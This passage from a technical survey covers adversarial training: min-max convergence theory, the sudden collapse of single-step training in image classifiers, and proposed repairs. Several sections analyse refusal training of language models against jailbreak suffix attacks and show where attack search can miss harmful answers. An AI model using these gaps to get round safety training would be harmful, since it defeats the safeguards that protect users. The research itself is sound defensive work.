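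Exact ties are rare, but near-ties also cause trouble if the steps are large enough. If the fiction prompt leads by a margin g, a step of size η against its gradient lowers Φ only when 0.6η is less than g. Near-ties appear to be common in image classifiers. In the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher presented attacks on the same image from different starting points. The attacks stayed well apart, but their losses clustered around one value far above the loss on the clean image.

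Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes several strong attacks and looks for a step that lowers the loss on all of them. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than PGD training early on, in networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalisation, a common rescaling of a network's internal values. But PGD training did better in networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this. Cevher adds in a lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

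One reason may be that training does not need every step to lower Φ. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* proves, for smooth losses concave in the attack, that the gradient at any best attack is a subgradient of Φ, a generalised slope that also exists at kinks. Methods that follow subgradients can converge with small steps even though some steps raise Φ. In the jailbreak example, a step against the fiction prompt makes the translation prompt the stronger one, so the next full search returns it and the next step is against it. Together the two steps lower both losses. The correction therefore removes a guarantee about single updates but keeps the long-run guarantee for exact attacks.

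The small size of the steps matters here. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which each side in turn adopts its best response to the other. Even for a linear classifier, this process may never converge, although the game has a unique pure Nash equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust.

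DDi also did badly in a later test on text, when *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applied it to classifiers of film reviews. Under one attack, a DDi-trained classifier kept an accuracy of 56.5%, against 17.8% for ordinary training. But its extreme confidence in its answers left the attack with little signal to follow. When the study rescaled the confidence before searching for attacks, then tried those attacks on the original classifier, accuracy fell to 18.4%. A classifier with normalised gradients but no adversarial training showed the same illusory gain, so DDi's apparent gain probably came from overconfidence rather than better descent directions.

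### When the attack stops short

Suppose there is a single best attack and the attacker finds one at distance e from it. If the defender's gradient changes by at most C per unit of movement in the attack, the gradient used in training is within Ce of the true gradient, ∇Φ. As long as Ce is smaller than the length of ∇Φ, a small enough step still lowers Φ. With C = 1, an error of 0.1 in the attack tilts a gradient of length 1 by less than six degrees. Once the true gradient has shrunk to length 0.1, the same error could cancel it, so an attack that is accurate enough early in training can be too rough near the end.

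The attacker does not know e, because that would require knowing the best attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced a quantity that can be computed during training, the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). It measures how much further the loss could rise within the allowed set if it continued along its current slope. For a box of half-width ε around the original image,

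$$c(\delta) = \max_{\delta' \in S}\langle \delta' - \delta,\ \nabla_\delta L\rangle = \varepsilon\lVert\nabla_\delta L\rVert_1 - \langle \delta,\ \nabla_\delta L\rangle$$

where the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. Take two pixels with slopes 2 and −1 and a budget of 8. The attack (8, 0) has a FOSC of 24 − 16 = 8, because moving the second pixel to −8 would gain another 8. If the slopes are still the same at (8, −8), the FOSC there is zero.

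Wang and colleagues then bounded the harm an unfinished attack can do. They assumed a smooth loss that is strongly concave in the attack, with curvature at least μ, and an attacker who continues until the FOSC is at most τ. Strong concavity gives e² ≤ τ/μ. The average squared length of ∇Φ over training is then at most a term proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, plus a constant, 2C²τ/μ. With C = 1, μ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the constant is 0.2, so the theorem cannot guarantee a gradient length below about 0.45, however long training runs. Lowering that limit tenfold requires a FOSC a hundred times smaller. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) has a similar bound for attacks with a limited number of steps, also with a separate term for the unfinished attack.

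In experiments with an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, attacks with a lower FOSC did more damage. Training with a well-chosen PGD step size gave a lower FOSC and better final robustness, but the distribution of training losses hardly changed, so the difference would not have shown in the loss curve. Wang and colleagues also found that replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs (passes through the training images) improved the final network. They therefore trained with a FOSC target that fell gradually to zero.

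This schedule helped less against stronger test attacks. On a larger network, its accuracy exceeded that of Mądry and colleagues' method by 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 points under twenty-step PGD, and 0.5 points under an attack by Carlini and Wagner, the strongest of the three. A low FOSC also doesn't guarantee a strong attack, because FOSC is zero at a weak local maximum and close to zero wherever the loss is nearly flat, as it can be under gradient masking.

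### Few steps and warm starts

A warm start saves work if the best attack moves slowly as the weights change. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* proves that, for a smooth loss that is strongly concave in the attack, a weight update of size Δ moves the best attack by at most κΔ, where κ is the condition number.

Let e be the distance from the stored attack to the best attack before the update. After the update, the distance is at most e + κΔ, by the triangle inequality. Each gradient step on the attack then multiplies the distance by at most some ρ below 1. Projection back into the allowed set cannot increase it, because the set is convex and contains the best attack. After m steps the new distance e′ satisfies

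$$e' \le \rho^m (e + \kappa\Delta)$$

If every update has the same size, the bound settles where e′ = e, at

$$e = \frac{\rho^m}{1-\rho^m}\,\kappa\Delta$$

For κ = 10, Δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, each update moves the best attack by up to 0.1. The table compares the settled bound with the bound for an attack that restarts each time at a distance of 1.

| Attack steps per update | Error bound with a warm start | Error bound from a fresh start |
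|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.12 |

A warm start with five steps per update does almost as well here as twenty steps from scratch. It has no advantage with one step per update, because the lag grows over many updates to nine times the movement in a single update.

The value ρ = 0.9 corresponds to κ = 10, since a standard gradient step on such a loss gives ρ = 1 − 1/κ. With one attack step per update, the lag is roughly κ²Δ, which is why the convergence theorem for two-time-scale gradient descent ascent uses a step size for the attack that is larger than the one for the weights by a factor of order κ². Because the lag is proportional to Δ, cutting the learning rate tenfold reduces the one-step error from 0.90 to 0.09, which is smaller than the error after five attack steps at the original learning rate.

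These figures apply when the attacker refreshes the attack after every weight update. When training draws a different batch of requests each time, a stored attack may go unused for many updates, and Δ must then include all the movement since the attack was last used. If each request returns after 20 updates that all push in the same direction, the five-step error rises from 0.14 to 2.9. A fresh start at distance 1 then has the better bound.

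### A stored attack on the wrong peak

The bound requires a single best attack that changes gradually as the weights change. If the loss is concave but not strongly so, two nearly identical sets of weights can have very different best attacks. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* handles this case by tracking how far the loss on the current attack falls below Φ, instead of the distance between attacks. Φ changes slowly when the weights do, and on a concave loss, climbing from any starting attack eventually closes the shortfall. If the loss has several separate peaks, the shortfall may remain, because a carried-over attack climbs the peak it is already on.

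In the earlier example 0.2θδ − cos δ, now with δ between −5 and 5, the peaks near π and −π both have height 1 at the best weight, θ = 0. Suppose the stored attack sits near π and takes enough steps after each update to stay at that peak. Gradient descent on this attack then pushes θ below zero. By θ = −2.5, the loss on the stored attack has fallen steadily from 1 to −0.44, so the training curve shows improvement, but the other peak has risen to 2.70, nearly tripling Φ. The FOSC stays near zero throughout because the attack is at a local maximum.

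The peak under the stored attack disappears when θ reaches −5, and by then Φ is about 4.7. The attack then moves to the other peak, where its gradient pushes θ upwards. The same thing happens in reverse once θ passes 5, so θ keeps swinging between roughly −5 and 5. This cycle comes from the warm start, in which each search begins at the stored attack. An attacker who began each search at a random point would find each peak about half the time when θ is near zero, and the taller peak more often as θ moved away, so with small weight steps θ would stay close to its best value.

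For a language model, the two peaks might be two ways of disguising a request. Small edits to a stored suffix can keep improving one disguise without reaching the other, so training removes the first weakness but may reopen one it had already fixed. Occasionally restarting the search from scratch reduces this risk but adds back some of the computation that reusing suffixes avoids.

### What one step solves

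FGSM exactly maximises the linear approximation of the loss, L(0) + ⟨g, δ⟩, where g is the gradient at the original input, so it maximises the loss itself when the loss is linear. It sets δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), which gains ε|gᵢ| in each coordinate and ε‖g‖₁ in total, the most that any allowed δ can gain under this approximation. This predicted gain equals the FOSC of the unperturbed input, because the second term of the FOSC is zero there.

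Curvature can make the true loss after the full step fall short of the prediction. If the loss has curvature of at most ℓ and there are n coordinates, the shortfall is at most ℓnε²/2. This bound grows with the square of the budget ε, while the predicted gain grows only linearly, so FGSM is reliable only when the budget is small enough.

A one-coordinate example has the loss L(δ) = δ − 1.5δ² and a budget of 1. The slope at zero is 1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the linear approximation gives a loss of 1. The actual loss there is −0.5, lower than the loss of 0 with no attack. The maximum is 1/6, at δ = 1/3. The loss is strongly concave with a single peak, so FGSM fails only because its step is too long. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches a loss of 0.156 after one step, then alternates between δ = 0.25 and δ = 0.5.

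Training on such an attack can reward updates that make the model less robust. Suppose an update turns the loss into 2δ − 4δ². The loss at the FGSM attack falls from −0.5 to −2, so the model appears more robust, but the true maximum rises from 1/6 to 1/4. The model has become more vulnerable to small perturbations, which FGSM misses because it takes the full step to δ = 1. Image classifiers trained with FGSM can collapse suddenly in a way that fits this description.

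Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, discuss earlier work by Zhang and colleagues that treats fast single-step training as a separate problem in which the attacker has a linearised objective. On this view, the method may solve that problem well, but we can infer little about Φ from the solution where the loss curves strongly. GCG avoids the worst errors of linear prediction because it tests candidate token swaps on the model before choosing one.

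### Whether refusal training is one min-max problem

Danskin's theorem applies only if the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. The refusal training of Xhonneux and colleagues meets this condition only for its away loss, −log(1 − p(target)), where p(target) is the probability of the continuation the attacker wants. This loss rises with p(target), so the attack that maximises p(target) also maximises the loss.

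Even this agreement depends on how the loss combines the token probabilities. Suppose the target has two tokens, and the away loss is the sum of −log(1 − p) over them. One attack gives the tokens probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5 and 0.5. The attacker prefers the second because it makes the whole target more likely (0.25 against 0.09), but the away loss is higher for the first (2.41 against 1.39).

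The toward loss, −log p(refusal), opens a wider gap. An attack can make the target likelier at the expense of other answers and leave the refusal as likely as before, or even likelier. In this invented example the defender adds the two losses with equal weight:

| | p(target) | p(refusal) | Away loss | Toward loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Attack A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1.11 |
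| Attack B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 3.00 | 3.35 |

The attacker chooses attack A, which lowers the toward loss. Attack B is far worse for the defender, and it is also far more dangerous if most of the remaining answers under B are harmful ones in different words. Even a perfect search for the highest p(target) would never return B.

When the attacker and defender share a loss, the defender can compute its gradient with the attack held fixed, because the attacker's response has no first-order effect on that loss. This usually fails when the losses differ. Suppose the attacker chooses δ to maximise θδ − δ²/2, where θ is the defender's weight, so that δ = θ, and the defender's loss is δ² − θδ/2. With the attack held fixed, the defender's gradient is −θ/2, so each update moves θ away from zero. But once the attacker responds, the defender's loss is θ²/2, which is lowest at zero. The updates therefore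 increase the defender's loss from every starting point except zero, even though the attacker solves its own problem exactly. Correcting the gradient would require estimating how the best attack changes with the weights.

Danskin's theorem still applies when an extra term does not depend on the attack, because such a term leaves the best attack unchanged. One example is the loss on ordinary conversations, which many methods add to prevent over-refusal.

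The two sides' losses can also differ deliberately. Robey and colleagues argue that even image classifiers should not use one loss for both the attacker and the defender. The measure that matters for these classifiers is classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It has no useful gradient, so standard training uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, for both sides. Cevher's lecture illustrates the problem with four classes. One attack leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.49 and gives a wrong class 0.51. Another leaves the correct class at 0.26 and the others at 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. Cross-entropy is 0.71 for the first attack and 1.35 for the second, so the attacker picks the second, even though only the first makes the classifier choose the wrong label.

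Robey and colleagues propose an alternative in which the attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class, maximising that class's score minus the correct class's score, and keeps the best result. If the largest difference is positive, that attack causes an error; otherwise, no allowed attack does. The defender still minimises cross-entropy at the chosen attack, because cross-entropy is high whenever the classifier is wrong. Under a forty-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had 45.2% accuracy at its best checkpoint and 45.0% at the end of training. Standard ten-step PGD training had a slightly better best checkpoint, at 45.9%, but fell to 39.5% by the end.

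Using cross-entropy for both sides can still guarantee robustness, although Robey and colleagues conclude that it voids all guarantees. Any error has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, about 0.69, so if the true worst-case cross-entropy is below that, no allowed attack succeeds. Above 0.69 there is no such guarantee, and an attack that produces a higher cross-entropy than another may still be harmless.

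Refusal training gives a weaker guarantee against harm. The probability of one target answer is only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, so even if a perfect attacker fails to elicit the target, the model may still give other harmful answers. A low toward loss does limit harm under the attack used in training, because the fixed refusal is not harmful. But the attacker did not choose that attack to make refusal unlikely, so a low loss there does not limit harm under other attacks.

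Letting the attacker maximise the defender's whole loss would restore a single min-max problem. But it might also lead the attacker to prompts that make the model produce nonsense, which lowers p(refusal) without doing any harm. Cross-entropy can similarly favour harmless attacks on images. Robey and colleagues avoid this choice because a CIFAR-10 image has only nine wrong labels, and the attacker can try each one. An attacker can't do the same with a language model because a request has too many possible harmful answers to list.

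Convergence can sometimes be proved even when the attacker and defender have separate objectives. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora have the attacker maximise a lower bound on the classification error, and prove that both the PGD attack and the training as a whole converge. Their result on training covers two-layer networks on linearly separable data. Language-model methods such as AdvGame, which give an attacker model and a defender model separate rewards, are far outside those conditions.

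## Experiments on image classifiers: the sudden collapse of single-step training

The theorems show that a weak inner attack can ruin training, but they do not predict when it will. Small image classifiers are useful for studying this because researchers can train many of them with little compute and test each one with attacks far stronger than the training attack. When the training attack is FGSM, a typical run goes well for ten or twenty epochs. Accuracy under multi-step attacks then drops to almost zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM rises.

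### How researchers found the collapse

In 2017 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported that networks trained on one-step attacks could classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute its step, so a network can learn to read the label from the perturbation. A year later Tramèr and colleagues described such networks as degenerate solutions to the min-max problem. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) summarises the explanation as gradient masking. Many researchers concluded that the one-step attack FGSM was too weak to train on.

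Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived the method and named its failure catastrophic overfitting. They found that starting the FGSM step from a random point in the allowed box, instead of from the original image, could prevent the collapse. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, tested against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Training attack | Step size | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
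|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 8/255 | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 2/255 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Accuracy on clean images does not reveal the failure, since the two collapsed networks are among the most accurate on those images. To stop a run in time, Wong and colleagues tested the network after each epoch with five-step PGD on a single batch of training images.

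Single-step training can produce real robustness when it does not collapse. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Wong and colleagues used networks small enough for exact verification, which proves for each image whether any allowed change would fool the network. When each pixel could change by up to a tenth of its range, 96.8% of images were verified as safe after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

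Wong and colleagues' explanation of the collapse has not held up as well. An FGSM step from the original image nearly always ends at a corner of the allowed box, and they suggested that the network becomes robust only at such corners. According to *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022), *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this directly and found that training on PGD attacks pushed out to the corners of the box did not cause a collapse.

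The random start also delayed the collapse more than it prevented it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Li and colleagues ran the random-start method 25 times on a 100-epoch schedule, and every run collapsed by epoch 70. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a one-step attack other than FGSM.

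### The collapse batch by batch

Training logs usually record robustness once per epoch, which is too coarse to show how the collapse happens. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current ("raw") weights and their exponential moving average (EMA), which keeps 99.95% of its old value at each update and takes the rest from the raw weights. The network collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds.

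Between two successive saves, the raw weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also measured the cosine of the angle between the FGSM step used in training and the direction PGD found. It fell from 0.82 to 0.00, which means the FGSM step had become perpendicular to the direction of a successful attack. A rerun with more frequent saves showed that the fall in robustness took about 75 batches.

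The EMA weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% throughout. This is partly because the latest 100 updates contribute only about 5% of the average, but the EMA often outlasted the raw weights by much more than 100 updates. The raw weights collapsed in 11 CIFAR-10 runs from a published benchmark. The EMA collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of these runs and never collapsed in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the EMA collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check, so averaging delays the collapse but does not reliably prevent it.

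Pan next tested weights along a straight line from the EMA weights to the raw weights, recomputing the training attack at each point. Across 12 pairs, saved before and after the collapse, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Yet on the lines that ended at collapsed weights, robustness fell by 69–77%, with the steep drop starting 60–80% of the way along. No barrier of high loss separated the robust weights from the collapsed ones, and the collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss. Pan concludes that the training loss does almost nothing to bring the weights back, so the noise of random batches can carry them out of the robust region.

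The loss may be less flat than the 7.5% figure makes it seem. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which under the usual convention lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to 0.64 and spreads the rest across the other classes. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, it cannot fall below about 1.44, while assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives 2.30. A change of 7.5% in a loss of 1.9 would then be about a sixth of the range between those two values.

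Noise also doesn't fully explain the run that Pan measured. Pan says the drift under plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, which eventually moves the EMA too. A persistent bias means something is pushing the weights in that direction, even if only weakly.

Measurements every 50 batches gave a short warning, with the cosine falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. No statistic that Pan recorded once per epoch gave a consistent warning. After the collapse, weak tests were misleading, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the network.

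Individual images also failed at different times. About 16% of the images that the network had classified robustly failed at least 100 batches before the median image. In these images, the correct class tended to have only a small lead over the next-highest-scoring class. Images failed in a partly similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

### Resetting to the average

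If the moving average of the weights (EMA) is still robust when the raw weights collapse, copying it back should undo the damage. After each training epoch, Pan therefore measured PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images and replaced the raw weights with the EMA whenever accuracy was more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far. Accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, and it dipped by at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse.

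Pan applied the reset rule to a stronger single-step method, which also trains the network to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. The runs with resets had a mean accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four strong attacks. Multi-step PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% in the benchmark Pan used for comparison.

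The evidence for the reset itself comes mostly from one run, because the rule triggered in only one of the four. Another seed had collapsed without the rule but survived with it, even though no reset took place. Pan notes that adding measurements changes the random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse, and this may explain that seed's survival. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

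In the run where the rule triggered, restoring the old weights was enough for training to recover, provided it happened in time. With the 8-point threshold, final accuracy was 50.61%. With a 10-point threshold, the run was identical up to epoch 18, but the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and final accuracy was 7.94%. A reset at epoch 18, chosen without looking at any measurement, gave 49.99%.

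The reset does not help plain FGSM training, where the EMA drifts with the raw weights. The rule reached only 38.34%, about the same as the EMA in the benchmark without resets. When Pan removed the limits on how often the rule could act, it reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was also losing robustness.

The rule can also miss a collapse altogether. In one run of the stronger method without resets, PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, at 59%, and the cosine also stayed high, but accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test images was only 25.6%.

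### What causes the collapse

Pan's measurements show how the weights move but not why the FGSM direction stops being useful. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some with much stronger experimental evidence than others.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-Step Adversarial Training*, attribute the collapse to distorted decision boundaries. FGSM training uses only the end point of each step, so the network can learn to classify that point correctly while misclassifying points along the way, as in the earlier example of FGSM on a curved loss. Wong and colleagues found some support for this when they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, because the perturbations tended to lie further inside the box than those for a robust network. But the experiment with PGD attacks in the corners is evidence against full-size perturbations being the sole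 cause, since it used only full-size perturbations and the network did not collapse.

*Abnormal adversarial examples* are attacked images on which the FGSM step lowers the loss it should raise. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2023) reports counts of them during training with a random start and a budget of 16/255. A few existed before the collapse. Their number rose 19-fold in the epoch of the collapse, and one epoch later it was 66 times the earlier level. During the collapse, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 batches, while the count rose from 0 to 70.

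Lin and colleagues propose a vicious circle in which training on abnormal examples distorts the network further, and the distortion produces more of them. To test this, they removed the abnormal examples from training, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training on abnormal examples therefore seems to speed up the collapse, but something else must produce them in the first place.

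Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for that cause in the data. Their experiment is the most convincing because they could switch the collapse on and off. They added a faint class-specific pattern to every CIFAR-10 image and varied its strength. Patterns much weaker than the attack budget had little effect. The attacker could not remove much stronger patterns, so the network could easily use them to classify images. When the pattern was about as strong as the budget, FGSM training collapsed at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, although it was stable at both on the original images.

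A pattern of roughly the same strength as the budget is useful on clean images but not robust enough alone, so a robust network has to combine it with harder features from the photograph, such as shapes. In a run with a pattern strength of 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the network on images with no pattern and on images with another class's pattern. Until the collapse at about epoch 8, the network used both the photograph and the pattern. Afterwards it relied on the pattern alone, much like a network trained without an attack.

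Combining the two kinds of feature makes the network more nonlinear. The curvature of the loss rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training, but it levelled off with PGD and ended 100 times higher with FGSM. FGSM relies on a linear prediction, which fails when curvature is high. As a control, the researchers removed everything in the photographs that overlapped with the patterns, so the network no longer had to combine the two kinds of feature. Curvature then stayed low, and training did not collapse under any setting they tried.

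Natural images probably contain features that play the same role, though the evidence is weaker. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of CIFAR-10, FGSM training at 8/255 reached a robust accuracy of 47.0% instead of 0.0%, close to the 49.7% from PGD training on the same filtered images. At 16/255, robust accuracy was still zero even with the filter.

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (ICML 2026) offers a fourth explanation, attributing the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives taken once in the weights and once in the input. This matrix measures how much the attack's gradient changes when the weights move, and how much the defender's gradient changes when the attack moves. A penalty designed to keep it stable prevented the collapse and made models at least as robust as multi-step training did.

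This explanation is the most closely connected to the theory. The earlier bound on the defender's gradient error was Ce, where C bounds the size of the mixed Hessian. If C grows tenfold, an attack error that was harmless before may be large enough to reverse the defender's update.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, a hidden rule that ties an answer to a small mark (the trigger) on the input. They propose that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for the correct class, an idea close to the earlier one of label leaking. To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised new perturbations for resembling it. The collapse disappeared in two network designs and on two datasets. In one case, with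 a budget of 16/255, final accuracy under 50-step PGD was 21% instead of zero.

Two findings cast doubt on the trigger explanation. Zhao and colleagues' own plots show that perturbations for different classes overlap almost completely after the collapse, although a trigger should keep them apart. They reply that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations turned into noise after the collapse and no longer lined up with the class patterns, even though the network depended on those patterns.

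The last explanation involves features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured how much a network relies on such features by comparing the features it uses for each pair of classes and adding up the positive similarities. In multi-step training, the score fell from 25.6 at the most robust point to 9.0 at the end, as robustness slowly declined. After a single-step collapse, it was 2.1. Averaged over the 90 ordered pairs of classes, the similarity was 0.28 at the best point of multi-step training and 0.02 after the collapse. But Wei and colleagues did not test whether preserving shared features prevents the collapse, so the loss of these features may be a result of the collapse.

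### Which explanations fit together

Most of these accounts can describe parts of the same process. The network's loss becomes more curved as it combines easy features with robust ones, which it needs to do, and the mixed Hessian may grow at the same time. FGSM then begins to fail on some images, which become abnormal examples, and training on them distorts the decision boundaries further. Once the attack is harmless, the network is in effect training on almost clean images. It no longer needs the harder features, including those shared between classes, and its clean accuracy rises.

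The explanations differ on what drives the changes in the weights. Lin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each update makes the next one worse, while Pan describes drift along a direction in which the training loss is nearly flat. Both could be partly right if the loop mainly weakens the attack and so removes what kept the network robust. Removing abnormal examples while recording the drift would help to distinguish the two explanations.

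The studies also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues found unusually large weights in collapsed networks and prevented the collapse by penalising them. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) reports that eliminating what it calls pseudo-robust shortcuts partly restored robustness. In Pan's network the damage was more spread out. Pan took the groups of weights responsible for the largest changes and reset them to their values before the collapse, but PGD accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% when the network was healthy.

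Preventing the collapse with a penalty does little to settle these disagreements, because penalties on abnormal examples, class-specific perturbations, large weights and the mixed Hessian can all do it. So can two earlier fixes, GradAlign and N-FGSM. A penalty may work by interrupting the process at any stage, or just by making the network smoother. The added patterns are better evidence because they produced a collapse where there had been none.

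### Is the collapse a form of cycling?

When plain FGSM training collapses, it converges to weights that resist little besides FGSM, rather than cycling. The collapsed network generally stays collapsed, whereas a cycling network would regain its robustness and lose it again. The loss on the training attack settles while the worst-case loss Φ remains high. If PGD can fool the network on every image, Φ is at least 0.69, the lowest cross-entropy possible on a misclassified image.

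With a random start, the behaviour is closer to cycling. Li and colleagues tested networks every ten batches over the last five epochs. One run that looked stable in the per-epoch log had collapsed and recovered within a few batches. Another collapsed at about epoch 26 and never recovered. They attribute recovery to the random starting point, which sometimes lets FGSM find a working attack again, so that training on that attack quickly restores robustness.

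To check this, Li and colleagues trained without the random start and switched to ten-step PGD for 20 batches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images fell sharply. The network collapsed and recovered several times but stayed robust overall. When they also restored the random start, collapses became much rarer. The repeated swings resemble cycling, but they tracked accuracy, not weights, so it is unclear whether the network returned to anywhere near its earlier state.

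The remedies for cycling also carry over poorly to this collapse. Smaller weight steps help in the theory, but Li and colleagues suggest that a small learning rate makes permanent collapse more likely, and Pan's averaging did not rescue plain FGSM training. After a collapse, the FGSM attack searches in the wrong direction and no longer responds usefully to changes in the weights, so slowing the defender's updates does not help.

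## Experiments on image classifiers: repairs, extra attack steps and reused perturbations

Once a network has collapsed, the FGSM step no longer points in a useful direction, so most repairs try to keep the attack effective before the collapse. They keep the loss nearly linear, add noise, adjust the step, start from a stored perturbation or take a few more steps. Most tests use CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The more informative ones also use 16/255, where several methods that are stable at 8/255 collapse.

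### Keeping the loss linear

FGSM is exact when the loss is linear, and Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion turned this fact into a training penalty in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Their method, GradAlign, compares the gradient at each training image with the gradient at a random point of the box around it:

$$\Omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

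Here η is the random shift, and the penalty is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. In an ordinary FGSM run, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch of the collapse. The cosine does not depend on the gradients' lengths, so the network cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking them. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

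The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five seeds at the end of training.

| Training attack | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random point | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

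GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets and also at 32/255, though accuracy there was only 12.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. When the penalty was too weak, some runs at 16/255 still collapsed. Even without the collapse, training with one attack step did worse than training with ten, by 2.5 points at the smaller budget and 4.4 at the larger one.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also explain why random starts help. The noise sometimes opposes the FGSM step, and when it adds to the step, clipping removes the excess. The recommended step of 10/255 therefore typically changes a colour value by only about 7/255, and curvature affects a shorter perturbation less. To test this, they trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no random start. When they stopped training before any collapse, accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full step.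 The random start only moved the collapse to larger budgets. Training worked up to 9/255 instead of 6/255, and at 10/255 accuracy was zero.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) later changed the penalty to align the network's raw class scores instead of its gradients, which halves GradAlign's training time and gives better results. In the same paper, using only the noise on the image, without alignment, still prevents the collapse.

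### Stronger noise

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, reached a similar method by examining how clipping affects a random start. Suppose the budget is 8 and a colour value receives noise of +5. A gradient step of +10 takes the perturbation to +15, and clipping brings it back to +8, so the step contributes only 3 of its 10 units. With more noise, the clipped perturbation becomes more like noise alone.

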